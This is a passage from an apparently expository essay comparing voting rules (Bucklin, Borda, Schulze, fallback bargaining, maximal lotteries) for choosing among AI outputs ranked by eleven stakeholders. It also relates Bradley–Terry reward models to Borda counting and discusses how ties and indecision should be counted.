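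The Bucklin rule and the majoritarian compromise reject A. Six stakeholders rank it last, so it has at most five supporters until last places are counted, and some other output always has six before then. Yilmaz and Sertel (1999) prove in *The majoritarian compromise is majoritarian-optimal and subgame-perfect implementable* that the majoritarian compromise never chooses an option that more than half the voters rank last. The argument for the majoritarian compromise is that a majority should get the best rank that any majority can agree on. In the example, that rank is second place, and nine stakeholders rank C first or second.

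This protects only majorities. If six stakeholders had put A first and five had put it last, A would have won at the first step, and the five could not have prevented it.

The protection is weaker than it sounds, even for the majority. Diss and colleagues call an option *socially acceptable* if at least as many people rank it in the top half as in the bottom half. The majoritarian compromise always selects a socially acceptable option when the number of options is even, but it can fail to when the number is odd and the group is large enough. With eleven stakeholders and five outputs, for example, an output could win although only two people rank it in their top two, six rank it third and three rank it in their bottom two, because eight people have it in their top three and no rival has that many. This failure is mild, but it means a developer can't assume that a majority rule will always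 find an output most people rank highly.

Brams and Kilgour show that fallback bargaining with unanimity makes the lowest rank anyone has to accept as high as possible. With B or C, nobody gets anything worse than their third choice, while A gives six people their fourth. De Clippel and Eliaz (2009) list other names for the rule, including "Rawlsian arbitration rule", after the philosopher John Rawls, who held that a just society should judge inequalities by how they affect its worst-off members.

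The comparison with Rawls is loose, because ranks don't show how much each person has at stake, and the person who ranks the chosen output lowest need not be the worst off. Requiring unanimity also lets one person override nearly everyone. If ten stakeholders rank the outputs A B C D and one ranks them D B C A, fallback bargaining selects B, although ten of the eleven prefer A. This seems excessive for a question of taste, but it is easier to accept when the dissenter would bear most of the consequences.

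Requiring unanimity doesn't always exclude A either. If one more person had ranked B last and another had ranked C last, every output would be somebody's last choice, and the count would have to continue to the final rank, where A ties with the rest. Brams and Kilgour describe the unanimous outcome as at least middling in everybody's ranking, which is true for two bargainers, but the formula from Merlin and colleagues shows that it can fail for eleven.

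### Choosing the quota

The quota limits how many stakeholders can be left with their last choice, provided the count stops before last places are included. The selected output then has at least as many supporters as the quota, and only the remaining stakeholders can have ranked it last. With eleven stakeholders, a quota of six allows up to five last places and a quota of nine allows up to two. If there are four outputs, nine is also the highest quota that some output always reaches before last places are counted, so it is a reasonable choice for a group that wants strong protection for minorities without letting every individual block an output.

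How many disappointed people are too many is an ethical question that can't be settled from the rankings, but the rankings can narrow the choice of outputs. Merlin and colleagues call an output an *efficient compromise* if it wins at some quota with the most-supporters step included. In the example, A, B and C are efficient compromises. D loses at every quota, so the stakeholders can rule it out without agreeing on an ethical principle.

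One could also choose the quota by comparing how bad each rule's selected output can be. *A Constant Metric Distortion Protocol for Approval Voting Given Plurality Polls* (Frank and Peters, 2026) represents stakeholders and outputs as points in a space, where outputs farther from a stakeholder suit them less. Many arrangements of the points fit the same rankings. A rule's *metric distortion* is the largest possible ratio of the selected output's total distance from the stakeholders to the best output's total distance. A ratio of 1 would be perfect, but no deterministic rule that uses only rankings can guarantee less than 3.

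In the example, such a ratio arises if B, C, D and the six stakeholders who rank A last are at one spot, A is two units away, and the other five stakeholders are halfway between. These positions fit the profile because a stakeholder equally far from two outputs may rank them in either order. The distances to A add up to 17 and those to C add up to 5, so A is 3.4 times as bad as C. If the five are instead at A's spot and the six are halfway between A and the other outputs, which are still two units from A, the distances to C add up to 16 and those to A add up to 6, so C is about 2.7 times as bad as A.

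Frank and Peters prove that the Bucklin rule and the majoritarian compromise have a distortion of at most 5 for any profile. The previous limit for the majoritarian compromise was 11. For a quota that is a share k of the stakeholders, the limit is the larger of

(2 − k)/k and (3 − k)/(1 − k)

It is lowest, at about 4.24, when k is about 38 per cent. A top-k count with a fixed k has no such limit. In the earlier example, B won although ten people preferred A. If those ten are at A's position and the eleventh person is halfway between A and B, B is 21 times as bad as A, and the ratio grows as more people join the ten.

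For eleven stakeholders, 38 per cent rounds up to a quota of five, which selects A. The Bucklin quota of six selects C. The theorem guarantees a distortion of at most 4.24 for a quota of five and 4.67 for six. That difference is too small to decide between A and C, particularly as both figures describe the worst possible profile rather than this one. The guarantee is much weaker for high quotas, with the limit rising to about 8.3 for nine and 23 for eleven.

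This is a serious objection to unanimity if the goal is the best total result, but a weaker one if the goal is to protect the worst-placed person. Adding up distances lets large gains for some people make up for losses to others, which high quotas exist to prevent. It also assumes that one person's distance is comparable with another's, and ranks were used partly to avoid that assumption.

Frank and Peters also propose a method in which stakeholders can approve different numbers of outputs. The organiser first announces how many first places each output has. Each stakeholder then approves outputs from the top of their ranking until the approved outputs together hold a set share of all first places. If the share is a half, the approved outputs need six of the eleven first places. The five stakeholders who favour A approve A, C and B. The four who favour B approve B, C and D, and the other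 two approve D and B. B wins with eleven approvals against C's nine.

This method has the same worst-case limit of 5 as the Bucklin rule but selects a different output, so a developer can't choose between them by that guarantee alone. It also needs a second round, though a system that already has full rankings can work out the approvals from them.

### Breaking the remaining ties

The Bucklin rule cannot produce a tie at the first step, because two outputs can't both have more than half the first places. *Control Complexity in Bucklin, Fallback, and Plurality Voting* (2012) notes that several outputs can share the highest count once second places are included, or at any later step. The lexicographic rule ties only when two outputs have the same count at every rank, which is unlikely in large groups but can easily happen among three or four people.

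When a quota of ten or eleven leaves B and C tied, the ranks can break the tie, but the winner depends on how they are compared. B has four first places and C has none. B also has the better average position, and six of the eleven people prefer it to C. But C is the third choice of only two people, while B is the third choice of five.

The tie-break should follow the reason for choosing the quota. A group that required near-unanimity to protect the people who do worst should next compare how many people end up in that position, which favours C. Kondratev and colleagues describe a rule that does this from the start. It selects the output with the fewest last places, breaks ties by the fewest places in the bottom two ranks, and continues upwards. B and C have no last places, and C has fewer third places, so C wins. Breaking the tie by first places would select B, but it would give priority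 to favourites instead of protecting the people who do worst.

Some ties will remain under any counting rule. A fixed order of the outputs would break them, but using the order in which the system generated the outputs favors earlier ones for no good reason. A random draw treats the tied outputs equally. The group should agree on a tie-break method before anyone sees the counts, because afterward everyone will know which method would give them the output they prefer.

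## How do these rules compare with Borda, pairwise majority and reward models?

The lexicographic rule selects A and the Bucklin rule selects C, but the Borda count and pairwise majority, two of the oldest voting methods, both select B. The Borda count is also closely related to how developers train reward models.

### Two ways to arrive at B

The *Borda count* gives an output one point for each output ranked below it, so among four outputs a first place earns three points, a second place two and a third place one. B gets 4 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 5 × 1 = 21 points, C gets 20, A gets 15 and D gets 10, so B wins by one point.

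Pairwise majority compares the outputs two at a time, without using their positions in the rankings. Each row of the table shows how many stakeholders prefer one output to each of the others.

| Output | Over A | Over B | Over C | Over D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| B | 6 | – | 6 | 9 | 21 |
| C | 6 | 5 | – | 9 | 20 |
| D | 6 | 2 | 2 | – | 10 |

B beats A and C by 6 to 5 each, and D by 9 to 2. This makes B a *Condorcet winner*, an output that beats every other output head to head.

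The totals in the last column are the Borda scores, because each time a stakeholder ranks one output above another, the higher one gains both a Borda point and a vote in the contest between them. The Borda count adds up an output's votes across all its contests, while pairwise majority counts only which output wins each contest. The two can therefore disagree, as they do here about last place. Pairwise majority ranks D above A, by 6 votes to 5, but Borda puts D last with 10 points because D loses heavily to B and C.

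Both methods reject A, which loses all three of its contests. An output that loses every contest can never win the Borda count either, because it gets less than half the votes in each contest, so its total is below the average score, which is 16.5 here.

B does well because it is the favourite of the middle stakeholder. When the outputs are arranged in the order A, C, B, D, every stakeholder ranks the outputs on each side of their favourite lower the further away they are. The economist Duncan Black showed that with an odd number of such voters, the middle voter's favourite beats every other option in a pairwise majority vote. Counting along the line, the first five of the eleven stakeholders favour A, and the sixth, who is in the middle, favours B.

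C comes within a point of winning the Borda count although it is nobody's favourite. Halpern and colleagues describe the usual complaint that broad, moderate acceptance can give bland answers an advantage over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike. Whether that is a fault depends on the request, since favouring bland answers is probably fine for a town's emergency plan but a poor way to choose a poem.

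### When majorities go round in a circle

A Condorcet winner doesn't always exist. For example, without D, suppose five stakeholders rank the outputs A B C, four rank them B C A and two rank them C A B. A beats B by 7 to 4, B beats C by 9 to 2, and C beats A by 6 to 5. Each stakeholder's ranking is consistent, but the majorities form a *cycle*, so whichever output the system returns, a majority would prefer another.

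In Schulze (2018), *The Schulze Method of Voting*, Markus Schulze sets out a method that deals with cycles by comparing chains of victories:

1. Find every chain of head-to-head victories that leads from one output to another.
2. Score each chain by the number of votes for the winner in its weakest victory.
3. Place output x above output y if the best chain from x to y scores higher than the best chain from y to x.

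In the cycle, A beats B directly with 7 votes. The only chain from B back to A runs through C, and its weakest victory has 6 votes, so A ranks above B. The weakest victory in the chain from A through B to C has 7 votes, and C beats A with 6, so A also ranks above C and wins. In effect, the method sets aside the narrowest majority, which is C's over A. The Borda count would choose B, with 13 points to A's 12, although 7 of the 11 voters prefer A to B.

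Schulze proves that his comparisons never form a cycle and that his method selects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. It would therefore return B in the original example. He counts more than 200 organisations that use the method. The software project Debian adopted it in 2003 by 144 votes to 16.

An older and simpler rule picks the output whose worst defeat is the narrowest. Schulze cites simulations in which it agreed with his rule almost 99 per cent of the time. But the simpler rule can choose the same output after everyone reverses their ranking, which would make that output both the best and the worst. It is also vulnerable to near-duplicate outputs, which a later section discusses.

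Another option is to choose at random. A *maximal lottery* gives each output a probability such that no other output, or mixture of outputs, would beat the lottery on average. For the cycle above, the probabilities are 7/11 for A, 3/11 for C and 1/11 for B. If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery always selects it. Halpern and colleagues point out that the lottery shows a disagreement that a single winner would hide, which is useful for a chatbot that answers the same question thousands of times. For a one-time decision, I expect people would find it hard to accept a result decided by a one-in-eleven chance, so a fixed rule such as Schulze's seems better suited.

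### Position dominance

Some comparisons between outputs have the same result under every sensible method of scoring outputs by their positions in people's rankings. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé, 2022) defines one output as *position-dominating* another if, for every k, at least as many people rank the first output in their top k as rank the second there.

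In the example, B's cumulative counts are 4, 6, 11 and 11, and D's are 2, 2, 6 and 11, so B position-dominates D. There is no dominance between any other pair of outputs. More stakeholders rank A first than rank B or C first, but fewer rank A in their top two. No stakeholder ranks C first, but more rank it in their top two than rank B there.

To see why this matters, take any points system that awards w₁, w₂ and w₃ points for the first three places and nothing for last place. If s₁, s₂ and s₃ are an output's cumulative counts, its total is

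(w₁ − w₂)s₁ + (w₂ − w₃)s₂ + w₃s₃

As long as a better place never earns fewer points, none of the multipliers is negative. B then gets at least as many points as D whatever the exact weights. Among A, B and C, the weights decide. If a first place is worth 1, a second place x and a third place y, the winners are:

- A, if 2x + 5y is less than 1
- C, if 7x − 3y is more than 4
- B, if neither holds and there is no tie

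The Borda count sets x = 2/3 and y = 1/3, and selects B. If every permissible pair of weights were equally likely, B would win 50 per cent of the time, C 43 per cent and A 7 per cent. There is no reason to choose weights at random, but A's small share shows that it wins only when later places are worth very little.

Position dominance can conflict with majority preference. Fioravanti and colleagues repeat an example that works with eleven people. Four rank the options a > b > c, two rank them b > a > c, three b > c > a and two c > a > b. Option b has one more first place than a, one fewer last place and the same number of second places. The lexicographic rule, the Bucklin rule and the Borda count therefore all select b. But six of the eleven people prefer a to b and six prefer a to c, so a is the Condorcet winner.

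No points system can avoid this, because b's score exceeds a's by exactly the difference in points between first and last place. Rank counts don't contain the information needed to find a Condorcet winner, so a developer who stores only the counts can't identify one later.

If stakeholders can call a vote to replace the chosen output, that favors choosing a, because b would lose to a. Otherwise, b's better places in the rankings seem at least as good a reason to choose b as a majority of one is to choose a.

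Fioravanti and colleagues prove that every points system in which a better place never earns fewer points is *efficient* for position dominance, meaning that if it selects a dominated option, it also selects the options that dominate it. If each place earns strictly more than the next, a strictly dominated option can never win. The simplified Bucklin rule is also efficient, but it can leave a dominated option tied for the win. They also prove that no rule can exclude every option that loses to another by pairwise majority, because majority preferences can form cycles, and that well-known methods such as Black's and Kemeny's are not even efficient for pairwise majority.

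Their most encouraging result is that a wide range of rules select the same option when an automated system uses a certain kind of model of people's preferences. The model gives each option a typical value and adds independent random variation of a standard kind, such as a normal distribution with the same spread for every option. The rules then select the option with the highest typical value, and removing losing options doesn't change the winner. Position dominance and pairwise majority also produce the same order.

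The rules agree only because the model has already removed most of the disagreement, as with the averaged model of Noothigattu and colleagues. Such a model could not produce the eleven stakeholders' profile, because none of A, B and C dominates another.

### What the theorems of Arrow and Young rule out

Arrow's theorem, set out in the first section, shows that no method of ranking three or more outputs can meet all three of his conditions for every profile. Rules that count places give up *independence*, the condition that the collective order of two outputs depends only on how each person orders those two. Suppose one of the five stakeholders who rank the outputs A C B D moves C to the top. A and B now have four first places each, and B wins the tie under the lexicographic rule because it has two second places to A's one. The winner has changed from A to B even though nobody has changed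 their mind about A and B. If a second stakeholder makes the same move, C overtakes B in the Borda count by 22 points to 21, again without anyone changing their mind about B and C.

Pairwise majority keeps independence, but it can't always produce a ranking because majority preferences can form cycles. When the outputs lie on a line, as they do in the example, an odd number of stakeholders can use it without creating cycles. It then gives the order B, C, D, A and meets all three conditions. The theorem still holds, because it requires a method that works for every profile.

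It is debatable whether losing independence is a serious fault. In *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, Maskin argues that the condition is too strict because it prevents a method from responding to how strongly people prefer one option to another. He replaces it with a weaker condition, which lets the collective order of two options also depend on how many other options each person ranks between them. Only the Borda count satisfies this weaker condition along with several others that most voting rules meet.

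Borda treats the number of outputs a stakeholder ranks between two others as a measure of how strongly they prefer one to the other. This measure is rough because it depends on which outputs the system happened to generate. A stakeholder who ranks C directly above B may care more about the difference than one who ranks two mediocre drafts between them.

The economist Peyton Young asked a different question, namely what happens when groups of different sizes combine. His theorem concerns rules that take any group's strict rankings of a fixed set of outputs and return one or more winners. Such a rule is a points system with fixed weights if and only if it meets three conditions:

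- **Symmetry.** The rule treats all stakeholders alike and all outputs alike.
- **Consistency.** If two separate groups have any winners in common, those are exactly the winners when the groups vote together.
- **Continuity.** If one group has a single winner, enough copies of that group can outvote any other fixed group.

*The axiomatic characterization of majority voting and scoring rules* presents this result alongside others and notes that Young's framework is close to Arrow's. The main difference is that Young's allows the number of voters to vary.

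The lexicographic rule is symmetric and consistent but not continuous. Suppose three stakeholders rank three outputs in the orders ABC, BAC and CAB. Each output has one first place, and A wins because it has the most second places. If we take a million copies of this group and add one person who ranks B first, B wins because it now has the most first places, and adding more copies would not change that. This is why the points in the previous section had to grow with the number of stakeholders.

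The Bucklin rule fails consistency. Suppose the eleven stakeholders represent one town and another town has nine representatives. Five of the nine rank the outputs C B A D and four rank them B A C D, so C wins in the second town with a majority of first places. C also wins among the original eleven. If all twenty vote together, no output has a majority of first places. Counting first and second places together, B has 15 supporters and C 14, so B wins even though each town chose C.

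A developer who collects rankings in batches would have trouble explaining that result. No points system always selects the Condorcet winner, as the example of a and b showed, so by Young's theorem any symmetric rule that does must fail consistency or continuity. Neither condition matters much, though, for a single group that ranks the outputs once.

### How a reward model counts votes

To fit a reward model to choices between two responses, developers most often use the *Bradley–Terry model*. It gives every output y a reward r(y) and turns the difference between two rewards into a probability:

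P(y beats z) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z)))

Two outputs with equal rewards each have a 50 per cent probability of being preferred, and a lead of one point raises the probability to about 73 per cent. Training adjusts the rewards to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. It minimises a *loss*, the sum of −log P over all the choices, where P is the probability the model gave to the option the person chose. The penalty is therefore large when the model gave a high probability to the other option.

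Suppose that each of the eleven stakeholders compares all six pairs of outputs and chooses according to their ranking, and that the model can give each output any reward it likes. Raising r(y) slightly changes the loss at a rate equal to the number of choices the model expects y to win, minus the number it actually won. At the minimum this rate is zero for every output, so

11 × (sum of P(y beats z) over the other outputs z) = choices that y won

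The right-hand side is y's Borda score. Adding half a win per stakeholder to each side, as if each output were also compared with itself and tied, means that all four outputs are compared with the same four outputs. An output's expected number of wins then depends only on its own reward and rises with it, so outputs with higher Borda scores must have higher rewards.

Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on rating tournament players. A reward model of this kind therefore applies a voting rule, even if its developer thinks of it only as a way to estimate quality from noisy data.

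For the example, the fitted rewards are about 0.44 for B, 0.34 for C, −0.14 for A and −0.63 for D. The order is Borda's, but the predicted shares are some way off:

| Comparison | Stakeholders who agree | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| B over C | 55% | 52% |
| B over A | 55% | 64% |
| C over A | 55% | 62% |
| B over D | 82% | 74% |
| C over D | 82% | 73% |
| A over D | 45% | 62% |

The model predicts that most stakeholders prefer A to D, but most actually prefer D. More data from the same people would not correct this. One reward per output can't represent a group in which A has five devoted supporters and six opponents, so the fitted model matches only each output's total number of wins.

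If the system returns the candidate with the highest reward, it returns B. A language model trained on these rewards may still favour A, because developers usually also penalise it for moving too far from its original behaviour. In the idealised case that Halpern and colleagues analyse, training multiplies the probability of each response by e^(βr), where r is the response's reward and β controls how strongly training favours higher rewards. With β = 1, the probability of B relative to A rises by a factor of about 1.8. If the original model gave A five times as often as B, the trained model would still give A more often.

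### When the reward model departs from Borda

The link to Borda depends on which pairs people compare. If the stakeholders compare only C with D, D with A, and A with B, then C beats D by 9 to 2, while D and B each beat A by 6 to 5. The reward model can fit all three results perfectly, with rewards of about 1.69 for C, 0.18 for B and D, and 0 for A. C leads by a wide margin because the data don't include comparisons of B with C or D, even though B has a higher Borda score than C and would beat it head to head. For a small set of candidates, comparing every pair equally often fixes this. Near-duplicate outputs cause a similar distortion by making some opponents appear more often.

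The ranking also depends on how developers prepare the data. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems reduce the choices about each pair to a majority vote before training. The model then orders outputs by how many of these votes they win, which is known as the *Copeland rule*. In the example, this gives B, C, D, A and moves A from third place to last. If all six majority results are consistent with a single ranking, as they are here, the unrestricted model has no finite best fit, because widening the gaps between rewards always reduces the loss. The order is still clear, but the sizes of the rewards depend on when training stops or on an added penalty for large values.

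The most important departure arises because a real reward model can't set each output's reward independently. It calculates all its rewards with one set of parameters, so it can score outputs that nobody has compared, but changing the reward of one output also changes the rewards of others.

### Unanimous preferences that training can reverse

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) tests this kind of training against two conditions from social choice theory. *Pareto optimality* requires the model to rank one output above another if everyone does. *Pairwise majority consistency* requires it to reproduce the majority's order of all the outputs, if the majorities form a consistent order and the model can express it.

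They studied linear reward models, which score an output by adding up its weighted features, as the Moral Machine model did. They proved that training with the Bradley–Terry loss, or with any of a broad class of similar losses, can violate both conditions even if the developer has everyone's complete ranking.

In a small example along the lines of their proof, three stakeholders compare outputs W, X, Y and Z, which have two features. Two stakeholders give the features weights of 1 and 3, and the third gives them weights of −1 and 0.

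| Output | Features | Value to the two | Value to the third | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 2, 1 | 5 | −2 | 0.87 |
| X | 1, 1 | 4 | −1 | 0.53 |
| Y | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Z | −0.01, 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.01 | −0.002 |

All three prefer Z to Y, but the model gives Z the lower reward. Its best weights, about 0.34 and 0.19, mostly reflect the disputes over W and X. Those outputs are far from the others, so misranking them raises the model's loss a lot, while Y and Z are so alike that misranking them adds almost nothing to it.

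The mistake still matters because developers train reward models to score new outputs. If a new output had features of −2 and 1, all three stakeholders would clearly prefer it to Y, but the model would score it about half a point lower than Y.

Ge and colleagues propose a different rule that meets both conditions. It gives first place to the output with the most head-to-head victories among those that the model could rank first, then fills second place and the rest in the same way, without ever reversing a unanimous preference. They also adapt a count of first places in this way, and show that the resulting rule always ranks a majority's favourite first. They stress that their results are theoretical and that they were not trying to outperform existing training methods.

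A more flexible reward model does not always prevent training from reversing a unanimous preference. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) show that this can still happen when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a neural network with one hidden layer, a fixed width and suitable limits on its parameters. They conjecture that the same is true of deeper networks and of transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

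These proofs construct a difficult set of outputs for each model size, and the sets get larger as the models do. They show that no fixed size prevents a reward model from reversing unanimous preferences on all data, but not how often large models do so in practice. Measuring that on a dataset of real rankings would be straightforward and more informative for developers than another impossibility proof.

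Hollender and Kraiczy also look for a solution in the data. They describe each comparison by the difference between the two outputs' features, which has a direction and a length. They prove that a linear model respects every unanimous preference, including those about outputs it has never seen, if the comparisons cover all directions evenly and have equal lengths, and at least two voters differ. In the example, the long comparisons with W and X would no longer outweigh the short one between Y and Z. Developers can easily equalise lengths by rescaling the differences during training, but covering all directions evenly is much harder with the thousands of features that language models use.

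Even with such ideal data, training can violate pairwise majority consistency. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this is a defect. If 51 per cent of voters have one set of weights and 49 per cent have another, the condition requires the model to adopt the first set entirely, and to switch to the second if support shifts by two percentage points. A compromise between the two may be better. Critics of the Moral Machine model objected to averaging for much the same reason.

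Their paper treats written principles, such as helpfulness and honesty, as the voters. Unanimity is more likely among a few principles than among many people. In the example, no two of the outputs A, B, C and D have the same order in all eleven rankings, so Pareto optimality doesn't rule out any of them.

### The utilitarian reply

A utilitarian, who wants the highest total benefit, can object that conditions such as consistency or electing the Condorcet winner don't account for how strongly people feel. If six people slightly prefer B to A and five strongly prefer A to B, choosing A produces more total benefit.

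*Optimal Social Choice Functions* examines which rule gives the highest welfare when the system sees only rankings, and finds that points systems play an important part. If a developer has a reasonable idea of how much each place in a ranking is worth on average, the best estimate of an output's total benefit is the sum of the averages for the places stakeholders give it. Those averages should therefore be the weights.

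Suppose each stakeholder's values for the four outputs are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. On average, their first choice is worth 0.8, their second 0.6, their third 0.4 and their last 0.2. These averages are equally spaced, so the Borda count is the best rule and selects B.

Suppose instead that most outputs are nearly perfect but a few are terrible. If the shortfall from perfection follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1, the average shortfalls for first to fourth place are 0.25, 0.58, 1.08 and 2.08. The total shortfall is then 7.42 for C, 7.58 for B and 13.75 for A, so C is narrowly best. A would be best only if first choices were worth far more than all others.

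This is a better argument for Borda than its simplicity, but it assumes that the stakeholders' values come from the same distribution. That assumption would fail if the five who favour A had much more at stake than the others.

Pairwise choices can reveal something about how strongly people prefer one output to another if their choices are inconsistent. Someone who barely prefers B to A may choose A on another day, while someone with a strong preference almost never will. Halpern and colleagues study people who choose this way, with values between 0 and 1 and a parameter η that measures how reliably they choose the output they value more. With one comparison per person, even the best possible rule can miss the highest total value by a factor of about η/2 in the worst case, when η is large. This loss grows with η because more reliable choices reveal less about how much people care. Maximal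 lotteries achieve that limit, while choosing the output with the highest Bradley–Terry reward can be at least twice as bad.

These worst cases favour a lottery that many groups would reject, so the more practical lesson is to collect better information. Halpern and colleagues describe work showing that, under certain assumptions, two comparisons from each person are enough to identify the mix of preferences in the population. Other researchers use response times as a sign of how strongly people feel. With eleven stakeholders, a developer can ask the six who rank A last how bad it would be for them, and the five who rank it first how much they would lose with B. Their answers won't be on a common scale, but they may well show whether B's majority of one reflects a mild preference or a serious objection.

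## How should ties and unranked outputs be counted?

So far the eleven stakeholders have ranked all four outputs without ties, but real stakeholders often don't. They may give two outputs the same rank, as some participants in OpenAI's study did, or rank only their first choice. How to count such a ranking depends on what the stakeholder meant by it.

### Four meanings of a tie or a blank

Suppose that the outputs are plans for a town, and a stakeholder either ties two of them or leaves both unranked.

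| What the stakeholder may mean | Example | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| The plans are equally good | Both would serve them equally well | Count a tie |
| They cannot compare the plans | One protects jobs and the other protects a river | Leave the pair unordered |
| They lack information | They have read only one of the plans | Give them the other plan and ask again |
| They do not want to decide | They would rather not choose whose street floods | Ask whether they accept the others' choice or a random draw |

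A small improvement to one plan helps to distinguish a tie from an inability to compare. If two plans are equally good for someone, a slightly better version of one should beat the other. But someone who can't choose between a plan that saves jobs and one that protects a river will probably still be unable to choose if the first plan saves one more job.

A tie is a poor way to record that someone can't compare two plans, because ties carry over. Suppose a stakeholder can't compare the river plan with either the old or the new jobs plan, but clearly prefers the new jobs plan to the old one. If both comparisons with the river plan are recorded as ties, the two jobs plans must tie as well, which contradicts the stakeholder's preference. A *partial order* avoids this contradiction by leaving some pairs unordered.

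### What people do when they can decline to choose

Researchers who model preferences often assume that people decline to choose only when the options are about equally good. McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) tested this assumption in *Indecision Modeling*. Participants answered 15 questions about which hypothetical patient should get the only kidney, based on each patient's age, alcohol consumption and number of young dependents. One group of 60 had to pick a patient, while another group of 62 could also choose to flip a coin.

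| Group | Votes for the more popular patient | Votes for the less popular patient | Coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had to choose | 751 | 149 | – |
| Could flip a coin | 581 | 74 | 275 |

The more popular patient got 83 per cent of the votes in the first group. If a coin flip meant indifference, splitting each coin flip equally between the patients should give that patient about the same share in the second group, but it gives 77 per cent. Ignoring the coin flips gives 89 per cent. McElfresh and colleagues rejected both ways of handling the coin flips (p < 0.01).

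If the two groups were otherwise alike, about 71 per cent of the coin flips would have been choices for the more popular patient had participants been forced to choose. Many people therefore seem to have had a leaning but preferred not to act on it. When the only difference between two patients was that one had three drinks a week and the other had four, participants overwhelmingly chose the lighter drinker if they had to choose, but most flipped a coin if they could.

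In a second study, McElfresh and colleagues tried to explain the coin flips of 106 people, each of whom answered 40 questions. A model in which people flip a coin when the options are close in value was the best fit for 29 people. A model in which they flip when both options are attractive was the best fit for 22, and a neural network that offers no explanation was the best fit for 30. Each model was trained on only 20 answers per person, so these numbers are rough, but a single explanation is unlikely.

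*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) distinguishes indifference from conflict. Someone deciding whether a runaway trolley should spare an old sandwich or a plastic bag has no strong reason either way, while someone deciding between their mother and a thousand other people has very strong reasons on both sides. A model that keeps only the difference in strength between the two sides' reasons can treat these cases alike, so Flanigan and Si add up the reasons for each side separately.

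They also reviewed transcripts of an earlier study in which 20 people talked through three choices about kidneys. Eighteen showed signs of indecision, such as hedging or going back and forth, and eight did so in at least two choices. One said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." Hedging alone is weak evidence of indecision, because people often hedge while thinking aloud and then reach a firm answer. In simulations, letting people report indecision considerably reduced how many questions were needed to learn their priorities, even when the report didn't distinguish conflict from indifference.

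### How much a forced choice can hide

As Halpern and colleagues pointed out, one forced choice per person can't distinguish an indifferent population from an evenly divided one. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out how much remains hidden when the population isn't evenly divided. They score a preference for one output as +1, a preference for the other as −1 and any other answer as 0. Three numbers then describe the population:

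- μ is the average score.
- α is the share of answers that are 0.
- τ is the variance between people's own average scores, which measures lasting disagreement.

Anonymous forced choices reveal only μ. If people without a preference guess at random, the other two numbers can take any non-negative values that satisfy

α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

Suppose a large population splits 6 to 5 between B and A, as the eleven stakeholders did. Then μ is 1/11, and up to 10/11 of the population could have no preference between the two outputs. More forced choices of the same kind would not narrow this range.

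The survey could measure α by adding an option to abstain, and τ by asking the same people again. When disagreement is lasting, two different people give conflicting answers more often than one person does on two occasions, and the difference between those rates is τ/2.

The second method assumes that people answer afresh each time, so someone who remembers and repeats a guess will appear to have a lasting preference. The kidney study also makes it doubtful that people guess at random, though Saravanan and colleagues note that lopsided guessing would hide even more. They tested their results only on simulated data, and their score of 0 combines ties, refusals and inability to compare. A developer who needs to distinguish these has to offer them as separate answers.

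### Three ways to count a tie

Now suppose the two stakeholders who put D first decide that B is just as good. Their ranking becomes B and D tied, then C, then A. B and D take up first and second place between them, and a developer can count those places in three ways:

- **Best place.** B and D each get a first place.
- **Worst place.** B and D each get a second place.
- **Shared places.** B and D each get half a first place and half a second place.

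| Convention | A's first places | B's first places | D's first places | Lexicographic rule selects | Bucklin rule selects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best place | 5 | 6 | 2 | B | B |
| Worst place | 5 | 4 | 0 | A | C |
| Shared places | 5 | 5 | 1 | B | C |

With shared places, A and B each have five first places, and B wins because its two half second places add up to one, while A has none. Best-place counting also changes the Bucklin winner, because it gives B a majority of first places and the count stops before C's second places are counted.

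Best-place counting rewards an output for being among a stakeholder's favourites, even if it is not the only one. It directly answers the question of how many people would get an output they like as much as any other, which is six for B. However, the two stakeholders have now given out four first places between them, and someone who ties three outputs gives out three. (A later section discusses whether people can gain by misreporting their preferences.)

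Worst-place counting favours outputs that a stakeholder ranks first alone. The two stakeholders who tie B and D for first give no first places, although either output would satisfy them completely. This is hard to justify if they meant that B and D are equally good. It makes more sense when a developer wants to credit an output only with places it is certain to hold.

Sharing gives each stakeholder one first place, one second place and so on, whether or not they declare ties. The shared counts are the average of the counts over every way of breaking the ties. The two stakeholders could break their ties in four ways, and B would win under the lexicographic rule in three of them. A would win only if both put D ahead of B.

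Best-place counting seems the most faithful way to treat a declared tie under the lexicographic rule, because the rule is meant to give as many people as possible a favourite. Sharing is more natural for the Borda count. When a person ties two outputs, Halpern and colleagues give each output half a win, which keeps the total number of points the same. With sharing, B has 22 points, C 20, A 15 and D 9.

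The developer also needs a rule for numbering the place after a tie. C is third for these two stakeholders because they prefer two outputs to it. If a form numbers their ranks 1, 1, 2, 3 and the developer counts the 2 as a second place, C gets eleven second places instead of nine.

### Stakeholders who like every output equally

If a stakeholder likes all four outputs equally, adding their ranking shouldn't change the winner. Under the lexicographic rule it never does, because all three conventions add the same amount to every output's counts.

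Rules with a quota are more fragile. If two people who like everything equally join the original eleven, best-place counting gives A seven first places out of thirteen, a majority. The Bucklin rule then selects A instead of C, even though the newcomers did not favour A.

Worst-place counting can fail in the opposite way. When an output needed the support of all eleven people, B and C tied once the top three places were counted. A twelfth person who ties everything counts as supporting nothing until last places are included, and by then everyone supports all four outputs, so all four tie. Sharing places equally among tied outputs can also fail. An output with six of eleven first places has a majority, but adding two people who tie all four outputs gives it 6.5 of thirteen, exactly half.

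The simplest remedy is to exclude from both the counts and the quota anyone who declares that they like all the outputs equally. A blank form should not count as such a declaration, because someone may have returned it only because they couldn't read the language of the outputs. Removing them would exclude a person who might have had strong views.

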